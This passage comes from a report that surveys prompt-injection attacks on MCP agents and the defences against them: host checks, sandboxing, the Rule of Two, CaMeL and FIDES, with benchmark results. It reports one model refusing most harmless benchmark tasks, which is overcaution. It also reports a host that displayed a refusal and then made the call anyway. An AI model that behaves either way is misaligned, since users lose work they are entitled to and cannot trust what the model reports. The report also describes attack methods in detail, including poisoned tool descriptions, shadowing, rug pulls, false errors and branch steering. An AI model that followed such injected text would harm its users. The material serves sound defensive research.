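An attacker can also send the same text to many people at once. If a thousand assistants read a hostile email and each has a 0.1% chance of following its instructions, the expected number of breaches is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. This average holds whether or not the outcomes are independent. But assistants in the same product use the same model and nearly the same system prompt, so they will tend to respond alike. Most hostile emails might then achieve nothing, while a rare one hijacks hundreds of assistants on the same day.

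### Whether a low failure rate is enough

The argument that the remaining risk is manageable rests on how quickly attack success rates have fallen. Opus 4.5 was the strongest model in the Gray Swan results that The Decoder reported at its release, and an attacker with ten attempts had a 33.6% chance of success against it. For Fable 5.1, on a later version of the benchmark, the figure is 0.7%. Companies already live with fraud and spam that they can't eliminate. If each attack takes more effort to develop and works on fewer people, many attackers will give up or look for easier targets. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5, but its stated aim is for agents to do high-value work without significant risk from prompt injection, which doesn't require perfect resistance.

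The opposing argument is that a security boundary has to hold against someone who is looking for the exceptions. A failure rate of one in a thousand is reassuring for a machine part because nobody is trying to trigger the failure, but an attacker is, and he can reuse any text that works. *The Instruction Hierarchy* borrows its central idea from operating systems, which enforce privilege in code, so a program without permission to read a file fails on every attempt. A language model has only learned a strong tendency to follow the ranking of instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

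The second argument is stronger wherever a single breach does lasting damage. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, and an insurer can price the losses, but nobody can recall a leaked private key or a patient's medical history. For tasks that involve such data, better training makes a breach less likely, but only designs that don't rely on the model's judgement can limit what the attacker gains from it. For an assistant that looks up forecasts and has no access to private data, a failure rate of one in a thousand is probably already good enough.

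## What can the host application check and restrict?

*MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where to place MCP defences, describes the host as central because every tool call passes through it. A fixed rule in the host's code, unlike a model, gives the same result however persuasive the attacker's text is. The hosts that researchers tested in 2025 had few such rules.

### The same attack in different hosts

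Zhao and colleagues ran their malicious servers, one for each of the twelve categories, in Claude Desktop, Cursor and a bare host built with the open-source framework fast-agent. They combined these hosts with five models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to make ten pairs. They tried each attack 15 times per pair, in a new conversation each time, and counted an attempt as successful if the attack worked and neither the host nor the model stopped it.

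| Part of the server used | Average success | Range across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration, startup code, and code behind tools, resources and templates | 100% | 100% |
| Tool output | 100% | 100% |
| Server name and documentation | 94% | 67% to 100% |
| Tool description | 89% | 0% to 100% |
| Resource output | 68% | 0% to 100% |
| Template output | 61% | 0% to 100% |

The resource and template tests covered six pairs, none of them with Cursor. The paper gives an average of 46.7% for template outputs, but its six results average 61%. Resource descriptions and template descriptions needed separate tests. None of the hosts let a model choose resources, so the researchers tested resource descriptions directly on the models, which picked the malicious resource 66.7% of the time. Template descriptions target the user, so the researchers only confirmed that Claude Desktop would display the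 attacker's form.

Six categories of attack succeeded every time. Five of them used configuration or code and did not depend on the model's judgement. The hosts accepted every launch setting, including one that exposed the entire disk, and never compared a server's behaviour with its stated function. The sixth used tool outputs, which did involve the model, but the hosts passed them on unfiltered and every model relayed the malicious content to the user.

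When an attack depended on the model's judgement, the host could change that judgement through its system prompt. GPT-4o followed the poisoned tool description in all 15 trials in fast-agent and in none in Cursor. When the researchers replaced fast-agent's one-line system prompt with Cursor's, the attack succeeded in only one of 15 trials. Changing a prompt takes little work, but this one protected only GPT-4o. In Cursor, the same attack worked every time on Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and 93.3% of the time on Gemini.

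The way a host packages content also affects whether attacks succeed. Claude Desktop gives the model a resource or completed template as a text file, while fast-agent puts it directly into the user's input. With Claude Sonnet 4, the resource attack succeeded 100% of the time in Claude Desktop and 13.3% in fast-agent. The template attack succeeded 93.3% of the time in Claude Desktop and 0% in fast-agent. Further experiments confirmed that packaging makes a difference. The higher success rates in Claude Desktop are surprising, because one might expect text in the user's input to carry more authority than a file.

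All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones resist poisoned descriptions much better. Each category also had only one test server, so the 89% comes from a single poisoned description. Having only one server matters less for configuration and code, because the hosts ran no checks there that another server could have failed.

### What the hosts did not check

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, compared the calls that models requested with the calls that hosts made. They tested Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline with up to three models each, running every test five times for each pair of host and model. When two servers each offered a tool called "send_email", Cursor always ran the one listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. Cursor added the server's name to each tool's name but didn't use the server's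 name when making the call. Cursor's developers classified this as a functional issue. All four hosts also tried to call tools that the user had removed, if the model found them in the conversation history.

Their results show that testing with one server establishes little. Cursor with GPT-4o had resisted all 15 of Zhao and colleagues' attempts, but a different poisoned description got the model to misuse a built-in tool in four out of five runs. Claude Desktop was the only host that sometimes blocked attacks, but it sometimes displayed a message declining the request and made the call anyway.

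Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tried four poisoned descriptions on seven hosts in November 2025:

| Host | Read private files | Log the user's activity | Disguise a phishing link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
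| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |
| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. The experiment can't establish this, because the hosts ran different models. Four used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow used Claude Opus 4, and Cursor used several models. Many attacks failed because the model refused, without any check by the host. Claude Code and Gemini CLI avoided the phishing attack only because they run in a terminal, which could not display a disguised link.

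The comparison is useful mainly as a list of which checks the hosts perform. Five of the seven hosts did not check tool descriptions at all, and the other two checked them only partially. The researchers recommend Claude Desktop and Cline for sensitive work, although Cline ran the remote script.

### Before a server starts

A host can first inspect a new server's settings. It can refuse settings that expose the whole disk, and warn about those that fetch the latest version at every launch or connect to a suspicious address. This check is easy to run because the settings are short and structured. But the instructions for many legitimate servers also use risky launch commands, so a strict host would reject those servers too. The check also misses malicious code in a server whose settings look safe.

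A host can also audit a server's code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested two automatic audits on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The audit that only read source code flagged both servers written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript, which it could not analyse properly. The audit that observed the servers as they ran flagged all nine, but running a suspect program is dangerous, so this audit needs a sandbox. Because all nine servers were vulnerable, the test doesn't show how often either audit would wrongly flag a safe one.

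A host can guard against rug pulls by recording what the user approved. It computes a hash of the server's package and of each tool description. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the original changes. At every launch, the host compares the current hashes with the stored ones and asks the user again if they differ. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, lists failure to store such hashes as a common weakness. A host that had locked postmark-mcp to an earlier version would never have run the version that copied users' mail.

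The main drawback is the number of warnings. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their listed description, packages or remote address, and 370 had moved their remote service to a different internet host. Among servers that changed, at least half did so on the first day. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, so a host that reported every change would mostly interrupt users unnecessarily. Reporting only a changed package or remote address, as Kraishan recommends, would produce fewer warnings, but it would miss a remote server that changes only its tool descriptions. The registry doesn't record those descriptions, so the host has to keep its own copy to detect such changes.

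Fixing a version also delays security updates. It doesn't protect against a server that was malicious from the start, and it can't detect new code on a remote server that keeps the same address and descriptions. A local server that downloads part of its code while running can also evade the check.

### Confining local servers

Running a local server as a separate process doesn't stop it from reading the user's files, as *My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out, and approving a tool call doesn't limit which files the server then opens. A sandbox can limit this access, and in *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) designed one modelled on Android's app permissions. Each server has a manifest listing the kinds of access it needs, and the user approves the specific files, settings and internet addresses. The system then runs the server in a container with access to those files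 and blocks connections to any other address.

Bühler and colleagues tested the sandbox on a server that tried to steal the user's private login key. Without the sandbox, the server took the key. When the sandbox blocked only network access, the server read the key but could not send it. When the sandbox also restricted file access, the server could not read the key. The sandbox also stopped a doctored Google Maps server that secretly switched to the attacker's address. In total, the sandbox blocked nine attacks, and it added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation.

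The sandbox could not stop a clock server whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another tool. The clock server stayed within its permissions, and the transfer tool contacted its intended service. The sandbox would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp either, because the blind copy could leave through the same mail service that the server needed for legitimate mail. A sandbox on the user's machine also has no control over a remote server.

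Someone has to write the manifests, and Bühler and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. They generated manifests for 296 popular servers and report that 80.9% were correct, but that figure is based on few replies. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, about three quarters of whom did not respond, and 17 of the 21 who gave a verdict accepted theirs. In another check, 28 of 48 generated manifests exactly matched ones written by hand. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which are more likely to stop a feature from working than to expose a file.

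A manifest offers little protection if its permissions are broad. About 83% of the 296 servers needed the network and 74% needed to read files, so protection depends on how tightly the manifest limits the addresses and folders each server can reach. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends making files read-only by default and allowing connections only to approved addresses. It also suggests running untrusted servers on separate, centrally managed machines, which makes monitoring and updates easier but adds delay.

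### Keeping servers apart

A sandbox separates the servers' programs, but the servers' tool descriptions and outputs still enter the same model context. As a first step, a host can identify each tool by both its name and its server when making a call. This would fix the mix-up in Cursor, but not shadowing, where the model calls the right tool with the attacker's inputs.

The host can prevent shadowing by connecting only some servers in each session. The clock server's description would then never reach a model that could transfer money. Separation also limits accidental leaks. *MCPHunt* (2026) gave agents eight servers, including ones for files, databases and web browsing, and looked for data crossing between them. GPT-5.4 behaved unsafely 19% to 27% of the time in three sets of risky environments, where a project's history might contain credentials, and never in harmless ones.

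Strictly separating servers makes an assistant less useful. The Sacramento request needs both the weather server and the mail server, so a host that kept them apart could not complete it. Combining them more safely requires an agent that plans its actions without reading untrusted text.

### Checking each call

Before running a tool call, a host can check that the tool still exists, that it belongs to the right server and that the inputs follow the rules. For the Sacramento request, one rule might allow mail only to recipients the user has named. The assistant then could not forward messages to anyone else, whether the instruction to do so came from the forecast or from the weather tool's description.

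Simple rules take almost no time to apply. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) reports that a small file-copying job took 2.28 milliseconds without checks. A list of permitted actions added at most 0.1 milliseconds, and a heavier policy system called ChainCaps added 7 to 8 milliseconds.

Writing good rules is harder. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) presents a system that decides whether to admit a tool and then whether to allow each call, given the current task. The system gathers facts about a tool from its description, its requests to the operating system, its effects in a mock environment and its source code. It then applies declarative rules, which state the conditions for a decision and leave the program to work out the steps. One example rule rejects any tool that can both run system commands and use the network. Reviewers can see which rule caused a rejection,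 but it is much harder to see why a model rejected a tool.

They tested the admission rules on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with unchanged descriptions, adding one source of evidence at a time:

| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Plus operating-system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
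| Plus effects in a mock environment | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The best overall result came from the first three sources, with 14 of 16 decisions correct, or 88%. The researchers also report an F1 score, which penalises both missed malicious tools and wrongly rejected harmless ones:

F1 = 2 × correct rejections ÷ (2 × correct rejections + wrong rejections + missed malicious tools) = 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86

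Both scores count a restricted tool as admitted, so they understate how much ToolGuardian limits harmless tools. It restricted or rejected every harmless tool, whatever evidence it had. Access to source code helped it identify one more malicious tool but also led it to reject two harmless ones, because legitimate administrative tools have powerful abilities too.

ToolGuardian correctly classified all 20 test scenarios for individual calls and sequences of calls. So did a version written in ordinary code and a language model given the same facts and full instructions. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score shows only that the rules worked as intended.

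Their tests with some rules removed are more informative. Without rules about combinations of calls, the version in ordinary code still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step ones. In one such sequence, an agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub. Each action is acceptable alone, but together they can leak private data. When the researchers removed the explicit rules from the language model's instructions, the model's accuracy fell to 75%, and four of its five errors blocked legitimate work.

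The software applied the rules quickly, but people had to write them, add exceptions and test them. Even good rules can't catch harm in a permitted action, such as emailing the right person false information from a malicious tool.

### Filtering what tools return

Output filters are meant to catch instructions and other hostile text in tool results. The hosts in Zhao and colleagues' test passed such text on every time. A simple filter can remove invisible characters, which *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, describes as a way to hide instructions from human reviewers. Attackers can also encode an instruction so that a keyword filter misses it.

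A language model can act as a more flexible filter. Beretta and colleagues used one short prompt to ask a model whether tool descriptions looked malicious. The model flagged the poisoned descriptions they showed and passed an ordinary calculator, though they call this a demonstration, not a finished product. Each check adds a model call, and the model can be wrong or deceived.

Hostile text that resembles a normal result is harder to filter. In one of Li and Gao's attacks, a tool returned a false error about a missing input, and the model fetched private data to supply it. Legitimate tools return similar errors, so a filter strict enough to block the attack would also disrupt ordinary work. Across the host–model pairs, the false errors worked 88% of the time, compared with 75% for poisoned descriptions. These rates are rough because each combination was run only five times, and Li and Gao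 meant them to show that the attacks were feasible.

The host can instead inspect the data that the model sends to a tool. Like GitHub's check for credentials, this works best for secrets with a recognisable format.

### Limiting tools and keeping records

A host can also offer the model only the tools that the current task needs. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a file-inspection task, which should not lead to a web tool call. If the agent can't send anything out, hostile text can't make it leak a file, even if it deceives the model completely. This restriction makes the agent less flexible, because people often discover halfway through a task that they need another tool. The host also shouldn't let the model add tools by itself after reading untrusted text, since an attacker could use that text to request the missing tool.

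The limits have to cover the host's own tools too. In Li and Gao's tests, poisoned descriptions succeeded 84% of the time when they targeted built-in tools and 60% when they targeted tools from other servers. Beretta and colleagues note that hosts don't always ask for approval before using their built-in tools. Asking more often would help only if users read the requests.

Logs can help someone discover an attack and work out what it affected, but they can't prevent it. Huang and colleagues examined seven hosts and could confirm complete logs that users can read only in Cline. They found none in Cursor or Langflow, and could not determine what Claude Code and Gemini CLI recorded. A log can reveal shadowing only if it includes the full inputs to each call and the tool descriptions in the model's context. Such a log will also collect passwords and private messages, so the host has to protect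 it.

A host can record only what passes through it, so even a complete log would have missed postmark-mcp's blind copies.

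## Can an agent be built so that a deceived model does little harm?

Training makes a model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, and a host can block some of the calls a deceived model makes. A developer can also assume that some attacks will get through and limit what they can achieve. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with databases, where programmers stopped a similar attack by keeping data separate from commands rather than by getting better at recognising hostile input. Language models have no such separation, so an agent's developer has to build it outside the model.

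### Three abilities that are dangerous together

An injected instruction can steal data only if the agent can access private data, reads text an attacker can influence, and can send information out. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and warned users to avoid it. The three abilities match the three stages of the parasitic toolchain attacks described earlier.

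An agent's ability to send information out is easy to overlook. An agent that can load an image from a web address can put stolen text in the address, and so can one that shows the user a link to click. When researchers reported leaks in released products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the channel that carried the data out. MCP makes such fixes harder because users combine servers from different authors, and no single vendor controls the combination.

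Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should find another reliable check. The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions that can do damage without leaking anything, such as deleting a file or making a purchase.

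The Sacramento assistant has all three, since it reads a stranger's forecast, can search the mailbox and can send mail. Its developer could remove any one of them. Sending the forecast requires Ana's address but not her messages, so the user would lose nothing if the mailbox search were switched off for this session. If a later request needed the search, the host could instead limit outgoing mail to people the user had named.

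An agent's abilities can also change partway through a task. In Meta's example, the agent browses the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The agent can't switch back, because any hostile text from the web is still in its context.

The rule is easy to apply but crude, because it counts an agent's abilities regardless of which data goes where. Under the rule, an assistant that sends a public forecast to the user's sister needs the same supervision as one that sends the user's tax return to an unknown address. Meta also acknowledges that a user may approve an action without reading the warning.

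### Keeping the planner away from tool outputs

In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never sees what the tools return. A quarantined model reads the returned text, for example to summarise it, but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as "$forecast-summary", and the privileged model can use that name to have the answer emailed to someone without reading it. Malicious text in a forecast may deceive the quarantined model, but that model can't call the email tool.

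*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) credits later researchers with finding a flaw in the design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. Anyone who can edit the notes may be able to make the model return a different address, and the assistant will then carry out the steps the user wanted but send the document to the attacker.

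*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has taken it in, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
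| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any results | Change the inputs to those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model returns |
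| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt the values that the program passes along |
| Context minimization | The host removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

The patterns suit some products better than others. A customer service chatbot can work as an action selector, because customers mostly need a few things, such as a link to their last order. For a software engineering agent, which has to read unfamiliar documentation and code, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend only the dual LLM pattern. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and suggest that developers build more limited agents instead.

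### The Sacramento request under CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known version of the code-then-execute pattern. It adds a record of where each value came from and who may read it. It could handle the Sacramento request like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tools' descriptions. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the forecast, has the quarantined model turn it into a message, looks up Ana's address in the user's contacts and sends the message.
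2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It calls the weather tool with Sacramento's coordinates and labels the result as coming from the stranger's server.
3. The quarantined model reads the forecast and writes the message. The interpreter gives the message the forecast's label, because one was derived from the other.
4. The interpreter looks up Ana's address and labels it as coming from the user's contacts.
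5. Before sending the mail, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might require that the address come from the user's request or contacts, and that Ana be allowed to read everything in the message. Both conditions hold, so the mail goes out.

If the forecast includes an instruction to forward Ana's recent messages to an outside address, the planning model never receives it. The quarantined model reads the instruction and may be completely deceived, but it has no tools, and the program has no step that searches the mailbox, so the attacker can only change what Ana reads.

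The labels matter most when untrusted text determines where something is sent. If the user asked the assistant to send the forecast to an address mentioned in Ana's latest email, the quarantined model would extract the address. The interpreter would label it as coming from that email, find that the policy didn't allow sending to it, and ask the user before sending anything. The same check would catch the altered address in Bob's meeting notes.

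FIDES, a similar system that Microsoft researchers describe in Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses two basic rules to combine labels. If the agent derives a value *z* from *x* and *y*:

- *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted.
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), so only people allowed to read both sources may read the result.

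If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, the agent may send a summary of both only to Ben and Carla. The rules are deliberately cautious, so a long summary that uses one harmless sentence from a public web page becomes untrusted as a whole, even if that sentence didn't affect the result.

These checks are more precise than a sandbox's. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an attacker can still get sensitive data out in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow email in general but block that message based on its contents and recipient.

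Someone has to write and update the policies, though. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper as saying that this burdens users and that prompt injection is not fully solved. He doubts that ordinary users can manage the policies and hopes for well-chosen defaults.

### How many tasks the agent can still complete

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. Attackers hide instructions in the data that the tools return. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's published results show it completing 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and no attack of the kind it is designed to stop succeeded. Seven percentage points seems a reasonable loss for that level of protection.

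Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *AgentDyn*, using 60 tasks they wrote in which the agent has to change its plan because of something it finds, such as a checkout page that requires a login. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models tested. An undefended agent using GPT-4o completed 53%, though attacks on it succeeded 38% of the time.

CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn because it fixes its plan in advance, and every AgentDyn task requires replanning partway through. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removed one way of continuing. But they found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need replanning, so AgentDojo, where CaMeL scored 77%, strongly favours it. How much a user would lose with CaMeL depends on how many of her requests are open-ended, which neither benchmark measures.

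Systems that can revise their restrictions during a task did better on AgentDyn, but still made the agent much less useful. One of them, DRIFT, plans the task at the start and checks any departure from the plan. Agents using DRIFT with the three commercial models tested completed 30% to 37% of tasks, and attacks succeeded about 1% to 3% of the time. Meta SecAlign, an open-weight model trained to resist injections, completed 55% of the tasks without such a system, but attacks succeeded 9% of the time.

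More capable planning models reduce the loss. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in teams of agents on an adapted version of AgentDojo. It compared agents without CaMeL, agents that each ran CaMeL, and agents running multi-CaMeL, an extension that also protects the messages between agents.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL |
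|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

Averaged across the models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and never with multi-CaMeL. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test, and this partly explains its low completion rates. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either CaMeL or multi-CaMeL.

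Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss in performance modest for the strongest models. That is a generous description, since GPT-5.5 fell from 87% to 66% on one benchmark, although it lost only 8 points on another that covers industrial maintenance tasks. The figures also leave out some of the drawbacks of a full system, because the researchers tested the fixed plans without policies on where data could go.

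Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so on this benchmark CaMeL made it less useful and no safer. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones might have succeeded, as they did against Claude Opus 5 in the tests described earlier. CaMeL's main benefit is protection against attacks nobody has written yet, and a fixed set of attacks can't measure that.

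The financial cost is easier to estimate. With *SPIDES* (2026), which tracks data in browser agents, each task cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of the 41 prompt injection defences it reviewed required extra computing.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defended agents. In practice, many undefended agents ask the user to approve every consequential action, but benchmarks let them act freely. An agent that tracks labels has to ask only when it can't show that an action complies with the policy. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking cut approvals by up to a third without reducing task completion. Kolluri and colleagues then built PRUDENTIA,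 which gives the planning model the policies so it can avoid unnecessary violations. FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as PRUDENTIA.

Asking users for fewer approvals is an advantage because they are more likely to read each request. But the researchers counted the approvals an agent would have needed and assumed the user would grant them, so they did not test whether people made good decisions.

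### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

Suppose a user asks her agent to do today's tasks from her to-do list. A program written before the agent reads the list can't include the right steps, because the steps are in the list. If anyone else can add to the list, she has asked the agent to follow instructions from a source that an attacker might control.

FIDES deals with this by letting the planning model read a hidden value when it needs to. Once it does, its context counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks its consequential actions or refers them to the user. The planner can also ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as a date or yes or no, which has no room for an injected instruction but may still be false. With policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and, using GPT-4o, completed 8% more tasks than a simpler planner under the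 same checks. Hiding text from the planner was not enough by itself, since attacks succeeded against FIDES too when the checks were off.

PRUDENTIA can instead ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which makes the text trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, she can endorse the email once rather than approve ten actions. But the agent then treats the whole email as her own request, so if an attacker has added an eleventh task and she doesn't notice it, the agent may carry it out without asking again.

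A third option is to write a plan with branches for everything the agent might find. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this with agents that operate a graphical interface, where almost every click depends on what is on the screen. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The researchers report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, a figure that allows five attempts at each of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. The defended agent completed 28% of the tasks on the first attempt.

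Branches also give attackers something new to exploit. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advert, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. In this attack, which they call branch steering, the attacker uses false information to choose which part of the plan runs, without adding anything to the plan. Checking the screen against the page's underlying code caught some fake notices but missed others.

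### Where the guarantees can fail

CaMeL's protection follows from its design, provided the software implements that design correctly, and doesn't depend on the probability that a model resists an attack. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a confidential email mentions a merger. If the email doesn't, the variable keeps its original label, even though its value now reveals that the email doesn't mention a merger. Each such leak is tiny, but CaMeL retries failed programs, and repeated failures can reveal more. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing Python with a simpler language that is easier to analyse.

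Combining agents that are each secure can also create a vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent coordinated two others, all running CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, but the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction never reached the coordinating agent's planner, but the planner's program put the summary into the request it sent to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent sent both the Slack message and the email.

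Multi-CaMeL prevents this by giving each request separate fields for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction field.

Few researchers have tested such systems against attackers who adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a model writes and updates. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to trick the rule-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach, but they concede that their attack may have been weak.

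### What a malicious tool can still do

CaMeL and its successors mainly address malicious text that reaches an agent through legitimate tools. Kolluri and colleagues state that both they and earlier researchers, including the CaMeL team, assume the tools' own code is trustworthy. These defenses therefore don't address several of the attacks in this report.

A malicious tool can misuse data that the agent was right to give it. If a user asks her assistant to email an invoice, CaMeL will confirm that the customer may receive it and pass it to the mail tool. If that tool were the postmark-mcp package, it would still send its author a blind copy. A policy that treats each server's author as a possible reader can keep private data away from the weather server, but it can't keep an email from the mail server that has to send it.

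A malicious tool can also return false information without trying to change the plan. The weather server could predict sunshine before a storm, and the assistant would send that forecast to Ana. The label would show that the forecast came from an untrusted server, but an accurate forecast from that server would have the same label. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks that only produce misleading text. The fake system log and the investment tool described earlier were attacks of this kind.

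The interpreter cannot control code that runs outside the agent, so only a sandbox or similar restriction can stop a malicious local server from reading the user's files.

The hardest problem for MCP is the tool description. A planning model needs to know what its tools do before it can write a program, so it reads their descriptions first. Costa and colleagues assume that these descriptions are trusted, and Peters-Gill and colleagues allow them to shape the plan. Neither is safe when a stranger wrote the server. If the weather tool's description says that all mail must go through a "relay" address, the planning model may write that address into its program. A policy that compares recipients with the user's contacts would catch this, but one that only checks for values returned by tools would miss it, because the planner supplied the address.

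CaMeL also needs more detailed tool descriptions than an ordinary agent does. Its planner writes the code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so the description must specify the exact format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information for every tool in their tests. A company that offers a fixed set of tools can write and check all the descriptions itself, which makes it reasonable to trust them. A user who adds servers from a public list usually has to rely on descriptions written by the servers' authors.

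## What can the protocol itself guarantee?

Every MCP host and server is supposed to follow the same specification, so a rule added to it could in principle protect every user. But the protocol relies on hosts and servers to enforce its rules by checking the messages they receive and rejecting any that break them. They can catch a violation only if it is visible in those messages.

Suppose the Sacramento weather tool declares that it returns a number for the temperature and a line of text for the conditions. The current specification, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires the server to return results in that format and recommends that the host check them. The host can reject a word where a number belongs, but it can't tell whether the temperature is right, and the line of text could contain an instruction to forward the user's mail. A format with only numbers would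 prevent such an instruction, but the server's author chooses the format.

Other rules can be enforced in the same way. A server can require proof that a caller has permission, and a host can detect that a tool's description has changed. But neither can tell from the messages whether a tool's code does what its description says and nothing more. For example, the postmark-mcp package copied its users' mail while its visible replies looked normal.

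### What the specification asks of hosts and servers

The MCP specification's security principles include getting the user's explicit consent before invoking a tool, but the specification also states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The US National Security Agency quotes that sentence in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

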